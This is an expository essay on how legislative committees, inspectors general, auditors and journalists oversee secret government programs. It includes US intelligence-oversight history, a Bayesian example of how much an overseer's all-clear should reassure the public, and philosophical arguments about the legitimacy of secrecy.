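# Proxy publicity: overseeing secret government through committees, inspectors general, auditors and the press

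## Who watches secret programs for the public, and why

Democratic governments keep part of their work secret, mostly in intelligence, defense and policing, and they usually let a few trusted people examine that work on the public's behalf. They do this because of a problem that the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Some policies that citizens might well approve would fail if officials announced them, so citizens cannot judge them, because "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process." *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen 2009) gives the example of the codebreakers who were reading Japan's diplomatic messages before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Had they told the public, Japan could have changed its codes and stopped them from reading further messages.

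Chinen starts from the common view that collective decisions bind people only if they have in some meaningful way agreed to them, and people do not really agree if the other side withholds relevant facts. An essay on the Blog of the APA (2026), a site of the American Philosophical Association, distinguishes two harms of secrecy. Citizens cannot hold officials to account for acts they do not know about, and they lose their part in making policies they must live under.

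Both complaints rest on the publicity principle, which says roughly that people who hold public power should act only in ways they could defend in the open. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, wanted actual openness. As Tyler explains in *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy*, he imagined a "Public Opinion Tribunal" made up of anyone interested in what officials did, with publicity as its only power. Immanuel Kant proposed a test that people can apply in their heads, under which a political maxim is wrong if it is incompatible with publicity.

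Kant and Bentham both allow some secrets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that Kant's test leaves some room for concealment because it applies to the maxim of an action, not to the action itself. Its example is a police raid on a local mafia. Publishing the date would ruin the raid, but keeping it secret hardly makes the raid unjust, and the police could openly defend a general rule that allows surprise raids. Bentham accepted limits on free expression for national security, but only with careful and independent scrutiny, so that officials could not use security laws to hide oppression.

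Proxy publicity turns Bentham's condition into an institution. Trusted people see what the public cannot, and report to it what they can. An overseer, in this sense, is any person or body that examines secret government work on the public's behalf. The obvious alternative is to wait and publish the files when they have lost their sensitivity, and most states do that as well; Dutch law, for instance, sets terms of 25, 50 and 75 years. But *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), a philosophical defense of limited secrecy, concedes that late disclosure offers little chance of a remedy. A committee that learns of a program while it is running can still do something about it. (Whether its approval also makes the secrecy legitimate is a harder matter.)

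### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs access, competence, independence and a channel to the public. Access to the relevant records, people and systems is the most fragile of the four because it usually depends on the agency under examination. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* observes that a committee has little independent information to work with if officials hand over only the documents that support the policy they prefer. Competence, the ability to understand the material, requires time and staff as well as knowledge.

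An overseer's independence depends partly on party ties. In parliamentary systems the government is drawn from the legislature, and committee members from the governing party may be unwilling to criticize their own minister. They also work in private, so few people will notice if they ignore a problem. The overseer's channel to the public is any lawful means it has of telling outsiders what it found. Discovering a crime does little for the public if the overseer may tell nobody, so it should at least be able to give an all-clear (no serious problem found) or an alarm (a serious problem found).

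These needs conflict. The legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser, whose work the same article draws on, recommends a group large enough to understand what it hears and to influence the program, but small enough to limit the risk of leaks. Each added expert makes the group more competent but also gives the agency another reason, or excuse, to withhold information.

### Classification, clearances and compartments

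In the United States, the agency that originates a piece of information decides its classification level. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) lists the three levels, which officials define by the harm that unauthorized disclosure would do to national security: damage for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. A clearance is official permission to see secrets of a given level, but the holder may also have to show a need to know the particular item.

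Some programs sit in compartments, which require separate admission on top of a clearance, so a person with a Top Secret clearance may still have no access to a Top Secret program. This is an obstacle for legislators, who rely on staff to sift through classified information. Members of Congress need no clearance, because their office entitles them to the information, but their staff often lack the clearances to do this work, according to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Each House member may have two personal staff with clearances, but neither can hold a clearance that gives access to Sensitive Compartmented Information. Senators also get two, or three if they sit on certain committees.

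Executive agencies, most often the Department of Defense, investigate congressional staff who apply for security clearances and decide whether to grant them. Congress's own security offices forward the applications. ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023) rightly describes a constitutional tension in this arrangement, since the branch under scrutiny decides which congressional staff may read the files.

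Theorists also call a secret shallow when citizens know that the government is withholding something, and deep when they have no idea that there is anything to withhold. Overseers face deep secrets too, since a committee can demand details of a program it has heard of but cannot ask about one it does not suspect exists. The right to ask questions is therefore not enough, and agencies must also have a duty to tell overseers what they are doing without being asked.

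### The overseers

American law requires agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant planned ones, and to report illegal acts and serious failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. For covert operations of particular sensitivity or urgency, the executive branch may instead brief only the "Gang of Eight", meaning the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the two senior members of each intelligence committee. Committee members answer to their chamber and their voters. They can question officials in closed session and write laws, but may say little in public about what they learn. House members, unlike senators, must swear not to disclose classified information except as their chamber authorizes. The resolution that created the Senate committee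 included a way to release secrets, and a 1976 U.S. Senate report on the resolution describes procedures even for cases where the President objects.

An inspector general (IG) audits and investigates an agency from the inside and reports to both its head and the legislature. The President appoints the CIA's IG with the Senate's confirmation. The law requires the IG to inform the intelligence committees about significant problems and progress in correcting them, with a report twice a year. No other overseer works as close to the records or the people who keep them. The public may get a redacted report or no report at all.

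Some theorists would assign oversight to boards of independent experts, chosen for their knowledge, because even a committee with opposition members might pursue a party agenda. Experts have no seats to defend and are supposed to act on reasons rather than interests. One such board, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, examines American counterterrorism programs and reports to the President and Congress. A board of this kind can read classified files and publish what remains after removing the secrets, but it controls no budget and passes no laws.

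Outside auditors check an agency's records or systems against a stated standard. Some work for the state, such as those at the Government Accountability Office, which serves Congress and requires clearances for some posts. Others work for private firms under contract, and the firm's client may be the body it is auditing. The statute or contract determines what auditors may see and publish.

Journalists have no security clearance and no right of access to secret programs. They see what sources are willing to give them, often at some risk to the source, and may learn about only part of a program. They answer to editors, readers and sometimes courts. Their access is the poorest of any overseer's, but they can reach the public most directly because an American newspaper does not need an official's approval before it prints.

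Some of the secret work these overseers have to examine now runs on software. An AI enforcement system uses AI to help decide whom a state or international body watches, stops, detains, penalizes or attacks. For example, a face-matching program at a border compares travelers with a watchlist and flags people for officers to pull aside. To check it, an overseer would want to know who put the names on the list, how often the program flags the wrong person, and whether officers ever overrule it. An overseer who can read documents but cannot test software will be able to answer only some of these questions.

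### How the system came about

Oversight of the CIA failed on all four counts for the agency's first quarter-century. Congress exempted the agency in 1949 from disclosing its personnel, budget and operations. In the Senate, two temporary subcommittees with no real authority oversaw it. They met rarely, typically with only the chair and the CIA director present, and kept no records, according to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026). Several of the senators in charge preferred this arrangement. Mike Mansfield of Montana proposed a joint committee on the CIA and had 35 cosponsors from both parties, but the proposal lost 59 to 27 in 1956, with ten of the cosponsors voting against it.

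On December 22, 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had violated its charter by running a large domestic surveillance operation against antiwar activists and other dissidents. Congress had also just learned how little the CIA had told it about operations in Chile and Southeast Asia. The Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974, the first law requiring reports to Congress on covert action, barred spending on an operation unless the President reported to Congress on why it mattered to national security.

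The Senate voted 82 to 4 on January 27, 1975, to set up an investigation, according to an *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian. Frank Church of Idaho chaired it, and the House began a parallel inquiry under Otis Pike. The Church Committee had eleven members, hired 150 staff and worked for sixteen months, according to *Church Committee Created*, an archived Senate page. It therefore had the staff and time to read and understand the files, which the old subcommittees had never had. In public hearings in the fall of 1975, it described, among other things, an FBI program designed to weaken the civil rights and antiwar movements.

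Even then, a permanent committee was not certain. Barry Goldwater, who sat on the Church Committee, wrote to a colleague that "the less we know about the CIA and what it is doing the better." In the spring of 1976 the Senate Rules Committee voted 5 to 4 to replace the proposed committee with another temporary study group, and Mansfield, by then majority leader, had to assemble a small group of senators to rescue the proposal. On May 19, 1976, the Senate created what became the Select Committee on Intelligence. A compromise reserved eight of its fifteen seats for senators from older committees with an interest in the field. The House created its own permanent committee in 1977.

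The Senate had sound reasons both for limiting service on its intelligence committee to eight years and for later abolishing the limit, which shows how hard it is to secure competence and independence together. It set the limit because, as Senator Abraham Ribicoff argued, members who stayed longer might acquire a vested interest in the intelligence agencies and become their apologists. It abolished the limit in 2004 on the ground that members needed more time to build expertise.

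Two statutes of 1978 added other kinds of overseers. The Inspector General Act put inspectors general into a range of federal departments and agencies, though the CIA got an independent one only through a 1989 act, after the Iran-Contra scandal. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act created a special court whose judges rule in secret on government requests to conduct surveillance for intelligence purposes inside the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secret Surveillance and the Crisis of Legitimacy* traces both the committees and the court directly to the uproar over Hersh's report. It is fair to call that report, by a journalist without a clearance, the trigger. But Mansfield's proposal was by then more than twenty years old, and the agencies had already lost much of their credibility over Watergate, whose burglars included several former CIA employees.

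Other democracies also divide the work, usually between a group of legislators and a body of specialists. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has members from both Houses of Parliament. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, heads an office that inspects how agencies use their surveillance powers. The Prime Minister can keep sensitive passages out of the committee's published reports. In Canada, a committee of security-cleared parliamentarians also reports through the Prime Minister, and the expert National Security and Intelligence Review Agency examines security work across the whole government. The Dutch parliament has a small committee on the intelligence services, traditionally made up of party leaders, which has had trouble getting information from the services. A separate review committee of specialists investigates whether the services follow the law and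 publishes its findings with the secret parts removed.

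## How much an overseer's word should reassure the public

When a committee examines a secret program and reports that it found nothing wrong, citizens cannot check the files themselves, but they can still treat the report as evidence. A negative medical test is reassuring only if people who have the disease usually test positive. Similarly, an overseer's all-clear is reassuring only if the overseer would probably have raised an alarm had there been something to find.

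### A worked example

Suppose an agency runs 1,000 secret programs, and 200 of them involve serious abuse. An overseer examines them all. It detects abuse 70% of the time and raises a false alarm about 5% of the sound programs. (These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones for any agency. The example is useful for seeing how the answer moves when they change.)

Of the 200 abusive programs, the overseer catches 140 and misses 60. Of the 800 sound ones, it clears 760 and wrongly condemns 40. An all-clear therefore lowers the chance that a program is seriously abusive from 20% to 7.3%, because 60 of the 820 all-clears are mistaken. An alarm raises the chance to 78%, because 140 of the 180 alarms are justified.

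The general formula is Bayes' rule. Let p be the chance of serious abuse before the report, d the overseer's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. Then:

Chance of abuse after an all-clear = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Chance of abuse after an alarm = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

At these rates, an alarm is much stronger evidence than an all-clear. The overseer is 14 times as likely to raise an alarm about an abusive program as about a sound one (70% versus 5%), but only about three times as likely to clear a sound program as an abusive one (95% versus 30%).

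The result also depends on how likely someone thought abuse was before the all-clear. Someone who starts at 50% will still put the chance of abuse at 24% afterwards, which is higher than the 20% the example started with. Someone who starts at 5% will end at 1.6%. Two people can therefore hear the same report, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to worry.

Changing the overseer, and keeping the 20% starting figure, gives these results:

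| Overseer | Chance of abuse after an all-clear | Chance of abuse after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One honest overseer who sees everything | 7.3% | 78% |
| Even chance that the overseer is captured | 14.3% | 78% |
| Overseer sees only 30% of the program | 17.2% | 51% |
| Two overseers with independent information, in agreement | 2.4% | 98% |
| Two overseers relying on the same agency briefing | 7.3% | 78% |

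In the second row, a captured overseer gives the all-clear whatever it finds. An even chance of capture therefore halves both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, to 35% and 2.5%. This makes an all-clear much less informative, but an alarm is as informative as before because a captured overseer never raises one. Censorship has the same effect. If the agency can block half of an honest overseer's alarms, silence from that overseer leaves the chance of abuse at 14.3% as well. If an overseer is forbidden to tell the public anything, its silence isn't evidence either way.

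The third row assumes that abuse is equally likely to be in any part of the program, so an overseer who sees 30% of it detects abuse 21% of the time. On these numbers, a narrow view weakens an all-clear more than a 50% chance that the overseer has been captured. An alarm also becomes weaker, because the false-alarm rate is still 5%. (If that rate fell in proportion to the detection rate, an alarm would still imply a 78% chance of abuse.) Assuming that abuse is equally likely anywhere is also generous. If the agency chooses which 30% to show, it will presumably leave out the part with the abuse, and the all-clear will be worth nothing. The public should therefore want to know how much of the program the overseer saw and who chose that part.

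A second overseer helps a great deal if it gathers its own information, because the chance that both miss an abuse is 9%, compared with 30% for one overseer alone. But if both rely on the same briefing and so make the same mistakes, the second report only repeats the first. Independent overseers can also disagree. If one raises an alarm and the other gives an all-clear, the chance of abuse is about 53%, which is too high to reassure the public.

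More overseers may also mean less work from each. Tobias Gibson, a political scientist, raises this problem in Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014). Oversight takes time and resources, so each body would rather leave it to the others. In the example, if two independent overseers each relax until they detect abuse only 40% of the time, two all-clears leave a 9.1% chance of abuse, compared with 7.3% after an all-clear from one diligent overseer. The pair does better than the single overseer only if each detects abuse at least 47% of the time.

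### When a listener can learn from a speaker

Citizens cannot observe an overseer's detection rate or its chance of capture, so they have to judge whether it knows enough and is being honest. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins analyzed this kind of judgement in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998). In the version of their model that Lupia (2004) presents in lecture slides, an uncertain voter has to choose between two options, and a speaker calls one of them better or worse. The speaker can lie, and the voter is unsure of the speaker's interests and knowledge. With nothing else to go on, the voter will be persuaded only by a speaker who seems to share the voter's interests and to know something useful.

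Three outside forces can take the place of those beliefs: a chance that somebody will verify the statement, a penalty for lying, and visible, demanding effort by the speaker. Courts rely on the first two. Jurors can believe a witness they have never met, partly because the other side's lawyer will cross-examine her and she could go to prison for perjury.

A committee that questions an agency can use all three, at least if it has the staff to check what officials tell it. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps among scholars of delegation. Some assume that bureaucrats will use their expertise to mislead legislators, and conclude that a legislature that delegates has in effect abdicated. Others see how much oversight legislatures carry out and assume it is enough. Both camps seem to reach their conclusions too quickly if whether oversight works depends on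 verification and penalties, which vary from one committee to the next.

Those forces are much weaker when the committee speaks to the public. The public usually cannot verify what it is told until there is a leak or the files are opened, and a legislator who falsely reassures it seldom faces any penalty except at the next election. Visible effort is the easiest of the three to supply. The political scientist Michael Colaresi, writing for Good Authority (2014), noted that the Senate intelligence committee took five years from the start of its investigation into CIA torture to publish even the executive summary, which clearly showed effort. But Colaresi also complained that no one had been punished for the abuses or the apparent deceptions that the report described, so an official considering deceiving the next committee would have had little to fear.

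The model is about what the voter perceives, which can be wrong. Everyone may like and trust an overseer who has been captured, or half the country may detest one who is telling the truth.

An overseer's known bias can make its word more valuable. Randall Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) showed that it can be sensible to prefer an adviser with a known leaning, because advice against that leaning carries so much weight. Suppose the chance of abuse is 20% before any overseer reports. A friend of the agency who objects only to flagrant abuse might detect 40% of abuses and raise false alarms about 1% of sound programs. This friend's alarm raises the chance of abuse to 91%, while an all-clear lowers it only to 13%. A hostile critic might detect 90% of abuses but also condemn 30% of sound programs. The critic's alarm raises the chance to only 43%, but an all-clear lowers it to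 3.4%, so an agency can better reassure the public if a critic clears it than if a friend does.

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule recommended something similar to presidents in *The Credible Executive* (2007). The public cannot tell a well-motivated executive from an ill-motivated one, and may refuse powers to an executive that would use them well. A well-motivated executive can show good faith by doing things that would be too damaging for one with something to hide, such as appointing members of the other party or submitting to an independent commission. Franklin Roosevelt put two Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the War and Navy Departments in 1940.

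The weakness of this proposal is that the executive chooses whom to invite. An ill-motivated president could, at little risk, invite a compliant opponent or show a harsh critic only a few selected documents. The invitation is convincing only if the other party picks the inspector and the inspector decides which files to see.

Hostile inspection also burdens honest officials. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles Police Department as its example, describes a choice between internal overseers who are biased against the people the agency serves and external overseers who make officials worry too much about being investigated. If a critic condemns 30% of sound programs, some of that worry would be rational.

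### Whether oversight wins public support

How much oversight should reassure people is a separate question from how much it does, which Colaresi has done the most to measure. He argues that a democracy can have both secrecy and public consent if its citizens know someone will be able to open the files later. Officials then have a reason not to abuse secrecy now, and citizens have a reason to support policies they cannot see. He often cites former CIA director William Colby, who wrote in 1976 that holding the agencies to account should strengthen American intelligence.

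To test the idea, Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, assembled a new dataset on democracies' legislative oversight powers, press freedoms, and freedom of information laws that cover national security. He analyzed international disputes with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the strength of contestants from a record of who beat whom. Democracies with effective oversight were more likely to win their disputes than those without it, and the model also predicted more enemy casualties for them. States that combined competitive elections with institutions that reveal old secrets had the highest chances of success.

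Colaresi's book *Democracy Declassified* (2014) extends the argument with data on major democracies from 1975 to 2005. *Democracy Transparency and Secrecy in Crisis* lists its three main findings: states with retrospective oversight spend more on their militaries, have more support for military action, and succeed more often in crises. The finding about support comes closest to directly testing whether oversight reassures the public, since winning a dispute is only distantly related to citizens' trust in a committee.

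These comparisons are between countries, and countries with strong legislatures and a free press probably differ from others in many ways that could help them win disputes. The measure also covers institutions rather than individual reports, so a citizen cannot use it to judge whether a given all-clear is true. In Colaresi's ranking, the United States had the strongest tools of any democracy for investigating the executive on national security in 1975, but had fallen toward the middle by 2005. Gibson objects that the book leaves out overseers within the executive branch, such as inspectors general, who gained powers over the same years.

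Two other criticisms concern how oversight is supposed to produce these results. According to *Democracy Transparency and Secrecy in Crisis*, nobody had yet shown that democracies with more retrospective oversight conduct foreign policy more secretly, as the theory implies they can. Helga Hernes, a former head of Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, finds Colaresi's work innovative but observes that such committees rarely deal with foreign policy and mostly examine surveillance of the state's own citizens. It is hard to see how this scrutiny would help a country win a dispute abroad, unless it raises trust in the secret services generally or the press and the information laws account for most of the effect.

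The public may also care less about secrecy than the theory supposes. In opinion polls, Americans seem to dislike covert action, meaning operations in which the government hides its own role. In a 2012 poll of 1,000 American adults, more supported direct military action than covert action to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. But people may dislike covert action because they expect it to fail or to involve nasty methods, not because it is secret. To separate these reasons, Myrick, in *Why So Secretive*, ran three survey experiments that varied whether the government had kept an operation secret from the public while holding its circumstances and outcome constant. Respondents only weakly preferred openness, and they cared much more about whether the operation had succeeded. Their preference for openness was clearest where secrecy brought no operational advantage.

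This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that oversight is what makes secret policy acceptable to the public, but Colaresi has a good reply. The experimenter told Myrick's respondents how the operation had turned out. Citizens often do not know whether a real secret program worked, and their main source is the government that ran it. Even a public that cares only about results therefore needs overseers to check the government's claims of success.

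A rise in public confidence is poor evidence that oversight is working, because people can also be reassured by someone who has checked nothing. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), which uses two survey experiments, argues that when unnamed officials selectively reveal foreign policy secrets, support for the use of force can rise because people infer from the disclosures that the policy is succeeding. An official who speaks anonymously risks little by exaggerating, and the audience cannot judge the official's interests or knowledge, so on Lupia and McCubbins's account it has hardly any reason to believe the claim.

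Alarms also seem to influence the public. Using data on congressional oversight of the war in Iraq, Kriner (2009) found that when Congress uses its oversight powers, it can shift public opinion and put pressure on the President to change course. The chief obstacle to oversight was that the majority party's partisan interests conflicted with its weak incentive to supervise the executive. The absence of an alarm should therefore reassure people less when the President's own party controls the committees.

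### Whether an overseer can make secrecy legitimate

If an overseer were never wrong, citizens could trust its word that a secret program involved no abuse, but they would still be living under a policy they had never been asked about. Can someone else's inspection make up for that?

One answer is that an overseer's word can reassure the public because people who disagree about what should be secret can still agree on who should look. Riese (2021), in *Enclosing Executive Secrecy*, studied how members of the German Bundestag argued over secrecy in intelligence agencies and public-private partnerships. The members did not agree enough on the reasons for secrecy to justify it on those grounds, so they had to justify it by procedure, through laws limiting secrecy and through what Riese calls proxy monitoring, in which some members examine secret material for everyone else.

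Riese also finds structural limits to this kind of legitimacy. A dispute over a planned German highway toll helps show why. Andreas Scheuer, the transport minister, was criticized for secret contracts with a private company and eventually let members of the Bundestag read them in its secret reading room. Months later, during a scandal over the contracts, he had officials remove documents from the room so they could be classified at a higher level. If a minister can do that, members can monitor on the public's behalf only as long as he allows it. Defenders of proxy monitoring can fairly answer that the fault lies in the access rules, which the Bundestag could change. The Bundestag did set up an investigative committee on the affair.

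The philosopher Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, offers a more basic justification for secrecy, but first rejects the idea that governments have a right to privacy as individuals do. Private matters are nobody else's business, but a government acts for its citizens and must account to them for what it does. Similarly, a stockbroker who ruined a client could not reasonably claim that the client's money was the stockbroker's private affair.

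Mokrosinska's own argument starts from a common view of political authority, that a democratic decision binds people because of how it was made, not because of its content. A citizen who thinks a tax foolish must still pay it if parliament passed it by fair procedures. Mokrosinska reasons that citizens therefore don't need to know a decision's content to authorize it. They authorize the power to make such decisions, under rules that they do know. A decision still loses its authority if, for example, the procedure behind it denied a minority equal votes, and citizens may also decide in which areas and on what conditions officials can classify information.

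The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks this cannot work, because people who do not know what the state is doing cannot see themselves as either agreeing or disagreeing with it. He adds that directives are supposed to guide people's conduct, and secret ones cannot guide anybody who has not heard of them. Mokrosinska replies that many secret policies are not meant to guide ordinary citizens. A foreign intelligence program, for example, guides intelligence agents, who know about it. This seems right for foreign intelligence, but it is less convincing for a secret rule about which travelers border officers should stop. The rule is addressed to the officers, but the travelers bear the consequences and might have acted differently had they known about it.

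Mokrosinska also acknowledges that citizens who authorize secret policies only within certain limits need some way of telling whether officials have stayed within them. Thompson's remedy for the secrecy dilemma is to publicize the fact of secrecy and the reasons for it. This helps only in part, since a general policy may look harmless while a particular use of it is outrageous. Mokrosinska therefore turns to oversight committees, among other devices. Her argument makes it less important for citizens to know the content of secret policies, but much more important for an overseer to know it.

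Necessity is a more familiar defense of secrecy than authority, but Mokrosinska (2022) rejects it in *Necessary but Illegitimate*. One of her cases is Poland, whose government would neither confirm nor deny that the CIA had run secret prisons there. Polish leaders saw the alliance with Washington as a guarantee against Russia and regarded the secrecy as necessary to national security. In her view, if officials may override the usual principles once a threat is grave enough, each new and unforeseen threat becomes a reason to lower the threshold again.

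She does allow that a community may look back on a secret act and have no reason, all things considered, to regret it. In her essay for the Blog of the APA, she calls this vindication, a term she takes from the philosopher David Owen. A vindicated act was still wrong, and the good it did does not justify it in retrospect. If that is correct, an overseer who approves an emergency program at the time cannot settle whether it is vindicated, because that judgement belongs to the political community, which can make it only after somebody has opened the files.

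### Who oversees the overseer

The political theorist Rahul Sagar raises an objection that applies to every arrangement of this kind. Committees that examine secrets must themselves work in secret, so citizens have to trust the committee just as they would otherwise have had to trust the agency. Elections and public opinion, the usual checks on a legislator, work only when voters have information. Appointing someone to watch the committee creates the same problem with the new watcher.

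Mokrosinska offers several replies. A committee can include opposition members, who, despite their party agendas, have their own reasons to challenge the government. In Germany the chair of the oversight committee rotates between the majority and the minority. Oversight can also run in several stages, and members may behave more responsibly if they know another body might read the record of what they did.

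A better reply may be that trust comes in degrees. In the worked example, if an overseer has an even chance of being captured, the risk of abuse after an all-clear is 14.3%. If a second body's checks reduce the chance of capture to 10%, the risk falls to 8.8%. If a third body reduces that chance to 1%, the risk falls only to 7.5%. Adding more bodies can never bring it below 7.3%, because even an honest overseer misses some abuse. The regress is endless in principle, but after one or two extra bodies, adding more achieves little, and it makes more sense to spend the money on raising the detection rate.

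Sagar could answer that the public cannot know that the chance of capture is 10%. If the only people who can vouch for the overseer also work in secret and depend on the same agency, their assurances are worth no more than a second all-clear based on the same briefing. I think the real disagreement is over whether the public ever gets evidence about its overseers through a channel the agency does not control.

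Suppose a newspaper reveals serious abuse in a program that the overseer had cleared. An honest overseer would have missed the abuse 30% of the time, and a captured one would always have cleared the program, so the chance that the overseer is captured rises from 50% to 77%. If it then gives another program the all-clear, the chance of abuse there is 17.5%. An overseer who raises an alarm cannot have been captured at the time, because the example assumes that captured overseers never raise one. After its next all-clear, the chance of abuse would be 7.3%, provided that the agency has not captured it since.

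## Briefing a legislative committee

The terms on which officials brief a committee about a secret program largely determine how far the committee's all-clear can be trusted. These terms cover which members hear about the program, how early they hear, whether their staff may join them and whether anyone may keep notes. In the United States, Congress has set some of these terms by law, and the President decides most of the others.

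### Who hears, and when

Agencies must keep both intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities, but covert action has its own rules. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines it as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The President must first sign a finding, a written statement that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding may follow within 48 hours. The committees must normally receive the finding before the operation begins.

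The exception is the restricted briefing, which the President may use if he determines that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential. He may then limit the finding to the Gang of Eight and any other congressional leaders he chooses, but must give written reasons. Within 180 days he must either open the finding to every committee member or give the eight leaders fresh reasons for not doing so, which he may renew indefinitely. In the meantime, the other members must be told that a restricted briefing took place and given a general description of its subject. This makes the secret shallow rather than deep for them, because they know there is something to ask about.

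A President can also give no advance notice, but must then inform both full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* points out that, as a result, a President who does not notify the eight leaders beforehand apparently cannot tell only those eight afterwards.

Congress created the exception in 1980, after a failed mission to rescue American hostages in Iran that Jimmy Carter had launched without telling the committees in advance. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, proposed that future presidents tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know." The sponsors expected the eight leaders to decide when to bring in their colleagues, under procedures that the committees would write. The Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in the committees'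 rules, and any that did exist seem to have come at the executive branch's insistence. In 2009 the House committee tried to take the decision to limit briefings away from the President, but the White House threatened a veto, and Congress settled for the written reasons and the 180-day review.

### Staff, notes and objections

Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service say that members at restricted briefings cannot take notes, consult a lawyer or discuss what they heard with committee colleagues, although the covert action statute does not forbid taking notes or consulting a lawyer. The two committee chairs receive a signed copy of the finding. The other members may have only their memories to rely on, which makes it hard to study the program or to prove later what officials told them.

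A member who objects has several options, most of them weak. Congress has no veto over a covert action, and in 1980 Senator Howard Baker made sure the law was explicit about this. Members can protest to the President or to the other leaders who attended. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from a contingency reserve that Congress refills every year, so the eight leaders could also urge their committees not to refill it. But they would first have to tell the committees why, which would break the secrecy of the briefing.

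A member could also announce the secret on the floor. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in debate, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee. But a chamber can punish its members, and an agency would presumably be slower to confide in a committee after one of its members had done this.

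### Warrantless wiretapping

In the weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain international calls and messages without a court order. One end could be in the United States if there was a reasonable basis to think that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. The inspectors general of five agencies later reconstructed the congressional briefings on the program in their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). On October 25, 2001, White House officials and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed the chair and senior minority member of each congressional intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* contrasts such four-member briefings with eight-member briefings, which have a basis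 in statute.

The NSA counted about 49 briefings for members and staff up to January 2007. Of these, 17 came before December 2005, when the *New York Times* revealed the program in a story it had held for more than a year. Briefings took place roughly once every three months while the program was secret, and more than twice a month afterwards. Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody at the briefings had ever suggested stopping the program.

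John D. Rockefeller IV, a Democrat from West Virginia, became vice chairman of the Senate committee in January 2003. His staff told UPI (2005) that he first heard of the program on July 17 of that year, and he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. He wrote by hand because, according to the Lear Center commentary *Read Rockefeller's Letter*, he could not tell even a typist. Media Matters (2006), a liberal press watchdog, reprinted part of the text. Rockefeller explained that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and could not consult staff or counsel. "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities," he wrote. He kept a copy in a secure place and released it on December 19, 2005, three days after the newspaper's story.

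The American Spectator's *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller* printed a scathing statement from Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman. Roberts said that senators have tools that give them real power over the executive branch, and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools." He said Rockefeller could have spoken to him or to others who knew of the program, objected during a briefing, or pursued legislation. Roberts recalled no objection at the many briefings they had attended together, but he did recall Rockefeller telling Cheney that he supported the program, most recently two weeks earlier. According to the Washington Times (2005), Rockefeller replied that the real question was whether the administration had met its legal duty to inform Congress, and that it had not. Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, announced that she too had written a letter of concern but could not release it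 because it was classified.

Outsiders had no good way to tell which senator remembered correctly. Since 2010 the law has required the President to record which members receive a restricted notice and when, but not what anyone says. Roberts was probably right that Rockefeller could have come to him. Legislation was much less realistic, since Rockefeller would have had to persuade colleagues to change a program he could not describe. His prospects did not improve much once the program was public. In February 2006 he proposed a committee investigation, but Roberts put off the vote, as the Federation of American Scientists recorded at the time. The committee later rejected the proposal.

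The inspectors general's account also suggests what a lawyer could have told Rockefeller. A single attorney, John Yoo, had written the opinions supporting the program in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Two lawyers who gained access in 2003, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, soon doubted the opinions. Yoo had argued that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act did not expressly apply to wartime operations. He had not mentioned that the act permits surveillance without a warrant for fifteen days after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress had considered war and chosen a short exception. Any committee lawyer allowed to read the opinions could have found this provision in the published statute. Yoo had also described some of the activities inaccurately. The dispute that followed nearly led several senior Justice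 Department and FBI officials to resign in March 2004, and the White House agreed to modify the program.

The fear of leaks does not fully explain why Rockefeller could not consult a lawyer. When the program began, Hayden explained it to 80 or 90 people in an NSA conference room. Giving each of the four members a cleared lawyer and a technical adviser would have added eight people. The same secrecy weakened the executive branch's own checks. The inspectors general found that excessive limits on access had kept the Justice Department from adequately reviewing the program's legality in its earliest phase.

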